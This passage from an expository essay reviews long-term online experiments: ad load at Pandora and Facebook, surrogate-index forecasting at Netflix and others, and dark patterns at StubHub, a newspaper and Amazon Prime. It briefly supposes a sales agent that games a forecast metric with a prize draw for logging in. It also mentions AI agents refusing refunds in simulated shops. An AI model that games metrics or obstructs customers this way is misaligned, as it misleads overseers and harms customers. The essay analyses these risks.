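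Playing more ads per hour reduces the total number of ads heard only if the elasticity is below −1, meaning that a 1% increase in ads reduces listening by more than 1%. Pandora's elasticity went from −0.02 to −0.07. A short test would have understated the harm threefold, but it would have correctly shown that more ads per hour increased the total number heard. Wilbur's 2008 study of television, which Goli and colleagues discuss, used observational data and estimated a much stronger response, with an audience elasticity of about −2.5. At that level, cutting ads would have increased the number that people saw. Goli and colleagues found that observational methods overstated the response at Pandora, though television may really be different.

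So an agent told to maximize the number of ads people hear would have raised the ad load, and its score would have looked good after one month and only slightly lower after 21. Waiting longer would not have exposed a mistake, because raising the ad load was the right choice by that measure. The harm was that people listened less, which would show up only if someone chose to measure listening.

Whether the extra ads were worth it for Pandora depends on what the ads sold for and what a lost listener would have brought in later. The researchers had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss policy implications for the company, and they say a full analysis of costs and benefits would need confidential data. The public evidence is therefore much better on the listeners than on Pandora's finances.

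### The second experiment: quick gains and slow losses

A later Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025), provides more evidence about revenue. It changed the ad load for more than seven million users over 18 months. This time the schedules went up to six breaks of three ads. An earlier draft, *Personalized Versioning* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2023), reports actual loads of 6.67 ads an hour in the heaviest group and 4.21 in the control group.

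According to the draft, ad revenue in the heaviest group stayed well above the control group's for the whole experiment, even as listening declined. Subscription revenue rose by about 15%. Measuring revenue is a more direct test than counting ads, and it also shows no reversal. But each group was a small share of Pandora's audience, so the result doesn't show what would happen to ad prices if the company played that many ads to everyone.

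People were quicker to subscribe than to reduce their listening. Subscriptions settled in less than six months, while listening took more than a year. A manager who reviewed the change after six months would therefore have counted all of the new subscribers but only part of the lost listening. The figures would have been accurate but would still have favoured more ads.

Goli, Reiley and Zhang also asked whether Pandora could profit by giving different people different numbers of ads. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how each listener would respond, and estimated that moving ads between listeners, while keeping the total the same, would raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing advertising profits. Pandora would have to increase the ad load by more than 22% to gain as many subscribers while giving everyone the same number of ads.

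The method works by giving more ads to people whom the ads are likely to push into paying. The researchers estimated that consumer welfare, meaning the benefit people get from the service after allowing for what they give up in money and time, would fall by 2% on average. People with a higher willingness to pay seemed to lose more. (The 2% applies to this personalized policy and is not an estimate of the harm from ads in general.)

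This is a fairly clear case of uncounted harm, since profits rise while listeners lose. The researchers could measure the loss only because they had modeled listeners' choices and used the model to estimate welfare as well as profit. Their 2023 draft also notes that switching between the free and paid versions takes some effort, which would let a company profit from temporarily showing a person more ads. The person subscribes to escape the ads and then doesn't bother to switch back.

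### Nine years without ads on Facebook

An even longer experiment at Facebook seems to support the opposite conclusion. Since 2013, the company has shown no news feed ads to a random 0.5% of its users, about 14.5 million people. Nils Wernerfelt, a former Meta researcher, told Kellogg Insight in *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) that technology companies keep such holdout groups partly to detect when too many ads start to affect other metrics.

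Wernerfelt and six others used the group to measure any harm ads do to the people who see them. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025), they surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries in the spring of 2022. They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month, which the person could only accept or refuse. Software chose the sum at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100. They told people that some of those who accepted would get the offer for real. Someone who values a month of Facebook at $30 has no reason to refuse $50 or accept $20, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

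The researchers then fitted a curve to the refusals in each group:

ln(share refusing ÷ share accepting) = a + b × ln(offer)

At the median valuation, half the people refuse and half accept, so the left side of the equation is zero and the median is e^(−a/b). The median was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more.

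The design has real strengths. The survey didn't mention ads, and users didn't know that there were two groups, so they could not adjust their answers to make a point about advertising. Most had also had years to get used to their version of Facebook. (The paper says that people in the ad-free group have never seen ads in their feeds, which is hard to square with its other figures. The median respondent had joined more than 11 years earlier, before the experiment began.)

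Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the result precise because they would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 a month, or 10% of what Facebook was worth to people. But $3.18 isn't small compared with what Facebook earns from ads. It happens to equal the company's average monthly revenue per user worldwide in early 2022, and is about a fifth of the figure for the United States and Canada. A cost of $2 a month to the typical user is well within the confidence interval. The study rules out that ads destroy much of Facebook's value to the typical user, but not that they impose a cost that is large relative to Facebook's revenue per user.

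### Less time, but no clear loss of value

In the week before the survey, respondents who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who did not, a highly significant difference.

At Pandora, the fitted line implies that listeners who heard no ads would listen about 7.6% more than the control group, which means that ads reduced ordinary listeners' time on Pandora by about 7%. This is only a rough estimate because it extends the line well beyond the ad loads that Pandora tested. Still, 7% is not far from 9.4%. Much of the apparent conflict between the two companies' results arises because Pandora's researchers measured hours of listening, while Facebook's asked people for a price.

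In the 2024 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that time spent on Facebook is a poor measure because an ad may simply send people to another website. Someone who clicks on an ad for shoes and buys them spends less time on Facebook but may be better off. Ads may also replace posts that would have held people's attention longer. This argument is reasonable but applies much less to Pandora, where an ad seldom gives anyone a reason to stop listening for the day. However, time spent is a record of what people did, while the valuations come from a survey. Of 381 people who later received a real offer by email, 170 accepted it and 113 stayed off Facebook for the full month. Some may never have seen the email, and others may have underestimated how much they would miss the site.

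The valuation also measures only what Facebook as a whole is worth to people, so if an ad leads someone to buy a bad product, the loss appears only if the person comes to value Facebook less. The median can hide a minority who strongly dislike ads. The comparison is between the usual number of ads and almost none, so Facebook can't use it to decide whether to add a few more. It also covers only the case where one person loses ads while everyone else keeps them. If Facebook removed ads for everybody, the prices of advertised products and the content on the site would change.

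The survey measured valuations only once, after years of exposure, so the paper can't settle whether the harm from ads grew over time as it did at Pandora. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it, which is a reason for some caution, although outsiders could hardly have run this experiment without the company.

### A search engine where more prominent ads increased use

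Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied an experiment in which people seemed to prefer more ads in the main column of search results. In 2017 a widely used American search engine randomly divided 3.3 million users into two groups for two months. One group saw the usual pages. For the other, the search engine raised the score an ad needed to appear in the main column, so borderline ads moved to the narrow right-hand column and ordinary results moved up.

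The usual pages had 20% more ads in the main column than the pages with less prominent ads. People who saw the usual pages made 2.47% more searches, and Sahni and Zhang estimate that these people brought in 4.3% to 14.6% more revenue.

Sahni and Zhang checked whether people were searching more because the results were worse, as happened with the bug at Bing. They found that people shown more prominent ads also started more search sessions, Bing's preferred measure. The difference continued after the experiment, when both groups saw the same pages again. The increase was larger among people who had previously used the search engine to look for one of its competitors. These people could leave easily, so they should have been the first to go if the ads had made searching more difficult. Together, these findings are good evidence that people found the ads useful.

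Sahni and Zhang's proposed explanation is that buying an ad gets a new website seen. A search engine ranks pages partly by how many other sites link to them, and a new business has few links however good it is. The newest tenth of websites received 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent, and the increase in use was larger for searches whose ordinary results were repetitive or had attracted few clicks.

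The experiment only changed the position of borderline ads and did not test a page full of them. The analysis leaves out frequent users because a coding error had assigned them to groups incorrectly. The researchers followed people for some time after the two months, but Pandora's listeners were still adjusting after a year, so the experiment could have missed search users slowly tiring of ads.

### What might explain the differences

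The most obvious difference is that a Pandora ad stops the music and makes the listener wait, while a search ad takes up space but hardly any time. Speaking to Kellogg Insight, Wernerfelt similarly contrasted waiting for a bad television commercial to end with scrolling past an ad on X or Pinterest.

Relevance probably matters as well. A search ad responds to something the person has just typed, and Facebook's auction favours ads the user is likely to engage with. Pandora sold its ads in advance to broad groups, such as men aged 25 to 44 in San Diego. People in such a group otherwise have little in common, so many of the ads must have been irrelevant to them. An experiment at Pandora that matched ads to listeners more closely, while keeping the number of ads fixed, would show how much of the lost listening came from irrelevance rather than interruption.

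Pandora and Facebook users also had different alternatives. A Pandora listener can switch to another music service or pay for the version without ads. Someone who leaves Facebook loses contact with friends there, and so may stay despite disliking the ads. This makes departures weak evidence of how much the ads annoy Facebook users. The survey partly addresses this problem because people state the price at which they would give up Facebook for a month, whether or not they would actually leave. But having friends there also raises that price. If a month of contact with them is worth $30, a $1 reduction caused by annoying ads will be hard to detect.

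The last possibility is that the people who minded ads most had already left Facebook, since only active users could take the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this is not a major problem, partly because people in the group with ads had held their accounts slightly longer on average. But that could also happen if ads drove away newer users. The researchers also added hypothetical long-standing users with extreme valuations to the group without ads, and still found no significant difference. However, the people whom ads drove away would be missing from the group with ads.

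The response rate also differed, at 3.1% among people without ads and 2.4% among people with them. Weighting can correct for differences in age or country, but not for a dislike of ads that makes someone less inclined to fill in Facebook's surveys. This problem affected Pandora's main result less because it came from listening records, in which people who had stopped using the service still counted toward the average, with zero hours.

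## Forecasting the long term from two weeks of data at Netflix

Pandora's first experiment ran for 21 months, and few companies will wait that long before deciding on a change. Most try to forecast the long-term result from early data, as Google's team did for ads with a model built on a few long studies. A more general method, the surrogate index, relies on customer records that a company already has. Netflix checked this method against 200 of its own experiments.

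### How the index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start from two sets of data, each with a gap. In a new experiment, analysts know which version each person got and what the person did in the first weeks, but not the long-term outcome. In historical records, they know both the early behaviour and the long-term outcome of other people, who need not have received the new version. The method fills the gap in the experiment with predictions from the records:

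1. In the historical records, fit the long-term outcome Y on several early measurements S and on background characteristics X, such as age. The fitted function is the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Use it to predict the outcome of everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

If the function is linear and software assigned people at random, this reduces to

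forecast effect = γ₁ × (difference in S₁) + γ₂ × (difference in S₂) + …

where each γ is a weight from the historical fit and each difference is the treated group's average minus the control group's.

In the earlier subscription example, a forecast based on sales alone wrongly favoured the pushy script. Suppose the company also records whether each visitor uses the service in the second week, and that its past customers give this index:

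yearly revenue = $10 × subscribed + $110 × used the service in week two

| | Honest script | Pushy script | Difference | Weight | Effect on forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribed | 10% | 12% | +2 points | $10 | +$0.20 |
| Used the service in week two | 10% | 6% | −4 points | $110 | −$4.40 |
| Forecast revenue per visitor | $12.00 | $7.80 | | | −$4.20 |

The forecast matches the true difference and is available after two weeks instead of a year. It works because, in this invented example, the subscribers who will cancel don't use the service in week two.

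### What has to be true

The method needs three assumptions. One is that no unmeasured difference between people affected which version they got. Random assignment ensures this.

Another assumption is surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to a set of early measurements. Together, these measurements must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A hidden common cause can also break this assumption. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are more likely to keep their subscription. A new feature may get people to watch more, but it doesn't give them more free time, so the historical link between viewing and retention overstates how much the extra viewing will improve retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this kind of confounding makes forecasts overstate long-term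 effects, and that engagement may even rise while retention falls.

The last assumption, comparability, is that the relation between early and late results in the records still holds for the new treatment. Athey and colleagues use advertising to show how this can fail. If past ads were informative, many people who clicked on them went on to buy. A clickbait ad draws clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so an index based on clicks forecasts purchases that never happen. Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably reduce the error.

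Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets alone. Checking them requires an experiment that ran long enough to measure the outcome directly. They used a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results, fitted an index to records from three other Californian locations, and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters. The index forecast a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect of those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded.

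Two quarters of data were too few and gave a forecast of only 3.3 points. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) likewise found that errors on data from this programme shrank as the data grew from two quarters to twelve.

The forecast's apparent precision came largely from the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six quarters of data were compatible with effects ranging from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Comparability failed a statistical test, since people in Riverside did about one point worse than people elsewhere with similar early records. The forecast was still good, perhaps because a shortfall that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when analysts subtract one from the other.

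### Two hundred tests

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked the method on Netflix's experiments with personalization algorithms. The 200 tests had 1,098 arms, meaning new versions that Netflix compared with a control group. The long-term outcome was the average of a daily metric over 63 days, and the index used only the first 14 daily values of the same metric:

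predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

The researchers estimated the weights from either the same members' behaviour in the 63 days before the test or data from a similar test. They then checked whether Netflix would have made the same decision with the forecast as with the measured 63-day result, assuming it launches a version when the gain is statistically significant.

Decisions based on the forecast matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, 79% had a significant gain over 63 days (precision). Of the versions with a significant 63-day gain, Netflix would have launched 65% based on the forecast (recall). The forecast would never have led Netflix to launch a version significantly harmful over the 63 days.

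The paper describes the 95% both as agreement on what to launch and as agreement on the statistical conclusion, which could be a gain, a loss or no significant difference. The second description does not fit its other figures. About 86.5% of the forecasts and 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so the conclusions must have differed in at least 7.5% of cases. If the 95% refers to launch decisions, the precision and recall imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 arms:

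| | Launch on the forecast | No launch on the forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant gain over 63 days | 62 | 34 | 96 |
| No significant gain over 63 days | 17 | 887 | 904 |
| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

The most common error was therefore missing a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for this by running more tests. At 65% recall, it would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could let it run up to 300% more. The argument is sensible if extra tests cost little and the company has enough good ideas to test.

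### What the agreement rate leaves out

A high agreement rate is easy to reach when most changes have no detectable effect. In the reconstruction above, a manager who never launched anything would agree with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time. The forecast is clearly better than never launching, since it finds most of the winners, but precision and recall are more informative than the 95% agreement rate.

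The early and full periods also overlap, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change raises the metric by 1% for 14 days and then lowers it by 0.25% for the other 49. The average over the whole period is

(14 × 1% − 49 × 0.25%) ÷ 63 = +0.03%

Members are worse off by this metric on every day after the second week, but the long-term result is slightly positive. Comparing the first 14 days with days 50 to 63 would have been a harder test.

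The short-run and long-run averages also come from the same people, so a group that happens to contain more heavy viewers will have high averages in both periods. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to expose this problem with placebo experiments, in which analysts reshuffle the group labels so that no real effect exists. The short-run and long-run "effects" are still strongly related, entirely because of shared noise.

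The Netflix study's full period of 63 days is also short compared with the 12 to 15 months that Pandora's listeners needed to settle. The study is good evidence that two weeks of data can stand in for two months when a company adjusts its recommendations, but it contains no evidence about what happens in the tenth month.

### When an agent optimizes the forecast

A company might score an agent that sells subscriptions on the surrogate index, since the index is available quickly and includes more than sales. The Netflix result would only weakly support this.

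One reason is the size of the changes. If there is a single early measurement that carries the whole effect, and its true weight under the new treatment differs from its weight in the records, then

forecast error = (old weight − new weight) × difference in S

If a change barely moves the early measurement, the forecast error is small even when the weight is badly wrong. Athey and colleagues make the same point more generally. Most of Netflix's arms had no significant effect, so they did not test the weights severely. An agent rewarded for a high forecast will look for actions that move the early measurements a lot. Historical evidence is also scarcest for such large effects, because experiments that produce them seldom run for long.

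The other reason is that an agent can change what an early measurement means. Suppose it keeps the pushy script but enters subscribers in a prize draw if they log in during week two. Now 110 of the 120 subscribers log in, though 60 still cancel after a month. The index gives

0.12 × $10 + 0.11 × $110 = $13.30 per visitor

against $12.00 for the honest script. Actual revenue is still $7.80, minus the cost of the prizes. Nothing about the early figures is unusual. Plenty of past customers subscribed and used the service in week two, so a check for values outside the historical range would find no problem. The records simply contain nobody who logged in to win a prize.

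More early measurements would help. The company could add viewing time, for instance, which a login alone does not raise. But the agent can target viewing time too, and participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe distrusted elaborate indices because managers need to know why a forecast moved. If the forecast rises solely because of logins in week two, somebody is likely to ask what caused the logins, and that question is harder to answer when the model has 200 inputs.

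A good index can be a better target for optimization than the raw short-term metric. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to learn a targeting policy, then checked the results against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month of data, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A policy that directly optimized one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. But the targeting policy only decided who should get a known treatment, which leaves much less room for unexpected effects than letting an agent invent treatments.

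### Changes that stay in place

Job training ends, but a new ad schedule or sales script usually stays in place. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that this difference matters even when the usual assumptions hold. The historical records describe people who never received the new treatment, so an index measured after two weeks forecasts what happens to people who get the treatment for two weeks and then go back to normal. At Pandora, such an index would have forecast the lasting effects of two weeks of extra ads, but the company wanted to know the effect of playing them indefinitely.

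Their alternative learns from the experiment itself how people change from one period to the next while the treatment continues, and projects those changes forward. In a simulated streaming service, the index with two periods of data gave the same estimate whether the treatment lasted one period or indefinitely, while the new method tracked the true effect. The new method assumes that the pattern of change persists and that analysts measure everything that drives it. When Tran and colleagues hid an important variable from the method, it seriously understated the effect.

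*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests a related approach on two real experiments at the messaging service WeChat, which lasted 7 and 20 weeks. The shorter one added recently used mini-programs, small apps inside WeChat, to the search history of half of about 1.3 million users. The forecast from two weeks of data overestimated the effect in week seven by about 5%. Averaged over both experiments, the bias was 59.8% lower than with two simpler forecasting methods. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test their version of surrogacy directly. Instead, they drop some of the measurements and see how much the forecast changes. This gives an idea of how sensitive the forecast is, but can't rule out that an important measurement was never collected.

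Researchers are also trying to relax the assumption about hidden common causes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with unobserved confounding. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) identifies which early measurements would let a short experiment correct for hidden differences between people who did and didn't receive a treatment in the past. That could help with an established policy such as job training, but not with a tactic an agent has just invented, because no one has received it before.

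### Learning from past experiments

Instead of studying how past customers behaved, a company can study how its past experiments turned out. If changes that raised a proxy metric also tended to raise the long-term metric, the proxy is a reasonable guide to similar changes. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, which used 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google, scores a proxy by

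proxy quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric. The signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments, and the noise is the random error in measuring them.

The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose clicks have an r of 0.6 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.5, while return visits have an r of 0.9 and a ratio of 8. Clicks then score 0.49 and return visits 0.30. With 16 times as many users, the noise falls by a factor of 16, so clicks score 0.59 and return visits 0.73. An agent that runs many small tests would therefore tend to end up with a quick metric that is less closely tied to the long-term goal.

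Netflix has used this kind of method. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix researchers compared launch rules on 123 past tests, which led the company to adopt a new proxy metric and compute it for 257 tests. The researchers chose the 123 tests because they were similar to the tests they wanted the metric to inform. Google's method makes a stronger assumption, that every new experiment is a random draw from the same population as the old ones, which is false when an agent selects its actions for their proxy scores.

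In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to forecast effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relations were linear, treatment effects should have followed the same trend as the metrics themselves, but they did not (p = 0.000023). For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the link between early and late effects also differed significantly between the most similar past experiments and the rest.

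Hartog and colleagues therefore forecast each new effect from the past experiments whose early effects looked most similar. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from two simplified versions of the surrogate index. They couldn't test the full version because they had no data on individual users. The method no longer requires every past experiment to be comparable, but it still needs some that are. If the prize draw produces the same early curve as a real improvement to the service, the method will match the draw with real improvements and forecast a lasting gain.

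They suggest that companies could also match experiments on other information, such as region or target population. For a sales agent, the useful information would include what it told or offered customers, and someone would have to read its messages to record that reliably.

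## Hidden fees, automatic renewal and hard cancellation

The pushy sales script and the prize draw for logging in are fictional, but many companies use designs that work in similar ways. Some sites reveal a compulsory fee only at the last step, some turn a trial into a paid subscription unless the customer objects, and some make it much harder to cancel than to join. Researchers have tested such designs in randomized experiments, and in two cases they tracked customers for a year or more. The real designs often stayed profitable much longer than the fictional script, which began to lose money in its second month.

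### Where honest persuasion ends

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) describes dark patterns as the work of designers who knowingly confuse or manipulate users. *The collective welfare dimension of dark patterns regulation* (Di Porto, 2024) contrasts dark patterns, which serve their designers, with nudges, which help people act in their own interest. Knowing who benefits helps identify a dark pattern but isn't enough, because an ordinary discount also serves the seller. A better test is whether people would still agree if the choice were clear and refusing were as easy as accepting. A seller passes this test by truthfully saying that the annual plan is cheaper and showing "Yes" and "No" buttons of equal size, but fails it by hiding the "No" in small grey type.

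Three kinds of design matter here:

- In drip pricing, a seller advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees later.
- In negative option billing, a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, describes it. Automatic renewal is the familiar example.
- In obstruction, a seller makes it tedious to leave or to get money back. (AI agents that refuse refunds in simulated shops do much the same thing by email.)

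Many people want a subscription such as a newspaper to renew automatically so they don't have to ask for it every month. Automatic renewal becomes a dark pattern when the seller obscures the renewal or makes it hard to cancel.

### Mild and aggressive pressure

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how many people accept an offer they probably don't want, and how they feel afterwards. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022), a set of slides for California's privacy regulator, describes large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. Participants spent the first ten minutes of a fifteen-minute survey answering questions about themselves. The researchers then told them they were being enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then with a monthly fee. Participants didn't know that the plan was fictitious.

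One group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who picked the second had to get past loaded wording and give a reason for refusing. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, each with a timer that made people wait before continuing.

| Design | Accepted the plan | Compared with neutral |
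|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | |
| Mild | 25.8% | 2.3 times |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 3.7 times |

The aggressive design got more acceptances than the mild one, so a company that counted only acceptances would choose it. But it also made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild design got an extra 145 acceptances per 1,000 people without a comparable backlash. A company that tracked customers' mood as well as sales would therefore have had a reason to drop the aggressive design, but it would have kept the mild one. Luguri and Strahilevitz infer that companies have most to gain from mild designs.

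Their other results suggest that people weren't judging the offer on its merits. When the survey used dark patterns, raising the price from $2.99 to $8.99 a month didn't significantly change how many people accepted. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated people, so the customers who lose most may be those least likely to complain effectively.

The experiment ended within minutes and nobody paid anything, so it can't show how many people would have cancelled when the first bill arrived or how long the anger would have lasted.

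### Fees at the checkout on StubHub

StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, tested drip pricing on real purchases. Buyers pay StubHub a fee of about 15%, so a $100 ticket costs about $115. From January 2014, the site had included the fee in every price it displayed. For ten days in August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to a version that didn't show the fee until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results for several million users.

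Visitors who didn't see the fee until checkout spent almost 21% more. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, partly because they chose better seats. Together, these two effects account for nearly all of the gain (1.141 × 1.054 = 1.20). The higher spending per buyer means the design also affected people who would have bought a ticket anyway. For example, someone who would have picked a seat costing $100 in total might instead pick one listed at $100 and pay $115.

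The fee surprised people. Visitors in the hidden-fee group were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but those who reached the checkout were 45% less likely to complete the purchase than people shown the full price from the start. Many of the rest seem to have decided that they were too far into the purchase to start again. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for cheaper seats.

In an earlier experiment in 2012, StubHub randomized games instead of visitors, displaying full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those games. The estimate is noisy (p = 0.076), but the effect is in the same direction as in 2015. Hidden fees were the norm on the site in 2012, so the 2015 result doesn't seem to come just from the novelty of hiding them.

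#### Did the buyers come back?

StubHub buyers in the hidden-fee group were 3.3% less likely than other buyers to stop buying over the next twelve months. If hidden fees had damaged customers' trust, these buyers should have been more likely to stop. StubHub keeps the baseline rate secret, but if half of the other buyers stopped, about 48% of the hidden-fee group would have stopped.

Blake and colleagues are right to be cautious about this result. The comparison covers only people who bought something during the experiment, so it leaves out anyone who saw the fee, closed the page and never returned. Buyers also learn that StubHub delivers, which might bring them back despite the fee. Among people who had logged in before the experiment, whether or not they bought anything, the difference in return rates shrank to 0.65% and was no longer significant.

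The churn figure also measures only the effect of ten extra days of hidden fees, because StubHub started hiding fees from everyone on 1 September and both groups used the same site for nearly all of the twelve months. A company would need to compare a year of hidden fees with a year of clear ones before deciding that the design loses it no customers, and nobody made that comparison.

Ticket buyers do not seem to have fully learned to add 15% to every price, although Google's users gradually learned to ignore bad ads. Hiding the fee still raised revenue by 15% among visitors with at least ten earlier visits, compared with 21.5% among new visitors. In the three months after the whole site switched to hidden fees, people who had already encountered them spent as much as people encountering them for the first time. Two-thirds of the visitors in the experiment had no recorded earlier visit, so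 most had little chance to learn. Being surprised by the fee for one concert may also not help much when buying tickets for another a year later.

### A newspaper that renewed its trials

A large European newspaper tested automatic renewal for much longer. Between May and August 2018, it offered trial subscriptions to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) followed these readers until April 2020 in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*.

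The newspaper randomly varied three features of the trial offer. The trial lasted two or four weeks, cost nothing or €0.99, and then either became a paid subscription automatically or ended unless the reader renewed. A technical error spoiled one of the eight combinations, the free two-week trial that ended automatically. After the trial, everyone could subscribe for €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. Readers who wanted to cancel had to phone, write, email or use a contact page.

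The effect of automatic renewal depended heavily on what the newspaper counted and when.

| Measure | Automatic renewal compared with automatic cancellation |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Days subscribed, first months after the trial | 20% to 38% more |
| Days subscribed, by month 12 | Fewer, and significantly fewer by month 20 |
| Cumulative revenue after the trial | Higher throughout, but not significantly by month 16 |
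| Readers who subscribed at any time | 23% fewer |

A manager who judged the offers by trial sign-ups would have rejected automatic renewal within two weeks. Judged by paid subscriptions in the third month, it would have looked excellent. By the end of the first year the advantage in subscriptions had gone, but the money already collected had not. Cumulative revenue never fell below that of the alternative, and the estimated gain was about 2.5 cents per reader, on average revenue of about 29 cents. (Fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed, which is why these amounts are so small.)

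Even that gain is uncertain. Dividing the paper's revenue totals by the number of readers in each group gives three direct comparisons between automatic renewal and automatic cancellation. For both versions of the four-week trial, revenue per reader differed by no more than half a cent. Nearly all of the gain comes from the two-week trial at €0.99, where automatic renewal earned about 6 cents more per reader. There is no obvious reason for a real effect to appear in only one of the three comparisons, so chance may explain much of the gain.

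#### Readers who forgot and readers who foresaw it

The extra subscriptions came mostly from people who hadn't got round to cancelling. Miller and colleagues estimate that someone who wants to leave has an 85% chance each month of failing to do so. At that rate, 14% of people who want to leave would still be paying a year later (0.85¹² = 0.14). In a small sample of readers who took the two-week trial at €0.99, 49% of those whose subscription renewed automatically visited the site in the following two weeks, compared with 91% of those who chose to renew.

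The researchers estimate that roughly half of readers are prone to forgetting to cancel, and that 83% to 92% of those foresee the problem and take a self-renewing trial only if it seems worth the risk. Readers could do this because the newspaper disclosed the terms. When the researchers showed the offers to 101 people online, 98 correctly identified whether the trial would renew. StubHub's visitors had no such warning when they chose a ticket. I think this difference explains much of the contrast between the two experiments, since customers can avoid an unwelcome term only if they notice it in time.

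The same contrast shows how easily data on existing customers can mislead a company. Among people who took a trial, those with automatic renewal were about thirteen times as likely to become paying subscribers for at least a month. A team that looked only at trial customers would judge automatic renewal a success and miss the readers whom the offer put off. PYMNTS's *Consumer ‘Inertia’ Boosts Subscription Firms’ Revenues by 200%* reports an estimate by Stanford economists that customers' inertia raises some subscription companies' revenue by 14% to 200%. Miller and colleagues argue that research on existing subscribers overlooks everyone who saw the terms and didn't sign up.

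They also suspect that the offer did lasting damage. After the trial, both groups faced the same prices and contracts, but fewer people in the automatic-renewal group later subscribed. The researchers call this "spite", meaning that the offer may have made readers think less of the newspaper. They estimate its value at about 3 cents per month, with a range from almost nothing to 10 cents, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

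They also simulated what would happen if the newspaper chose each reader's offer based on past browsing. A program maximizing the number of subscribers after the trial would give automatic renewal to 11% of readers, while one maximizing revenue would give it to 79%. Both would use the same long-run data, so the choice of metric matters here even when the company considers long-term results.

### Amazon Prime

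The best-known legal case about such designs concerns Amazon Prime, a $139-a-year subscription for faster delivery, video and other benefits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating in 2021 and sued Amazon in 2023. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the FTC alleged in its amended complaint that Amazon had led about 35 million people to enrol without realising it.

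Dabo (2025) reports in *Amazon to pay $2.5bn over Prime sign-up and cancellation practices* that the disputed enrolment screens included a page offering Prime to shoppers on their way to the checkout, the menu of delivery options, the sign-up for Prime Video and a single-page checkout. The FTC alleged that these screens confused people who only wanted to buy something.

Joining Amazon Prime could take one or two clicks, but the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the cancellation process. Customers had to turn down special offers and confirm their decision more than once. Amazon staff reportedly called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*.

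The FTC's complaint also alleges that when staff proposed clearer designs, Amazon's leaders slowed, avoided and even undid changes that they knew would reduce accidental enrolment, because those changes would also hurt the company's results. If the allegation is true, the sign-up figures contained evidence of the problem. When a clearer screen brings in fewer members, one likely reason is that some people had been joining by mistake. But a team whose job is to raise sign-ups will treat the drop as a failed test. The drop alone is not proof of mistaken sign-ups, since a longer explanation may also put off a few people who would have liked the service.

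#### What the court decided and what it didn't

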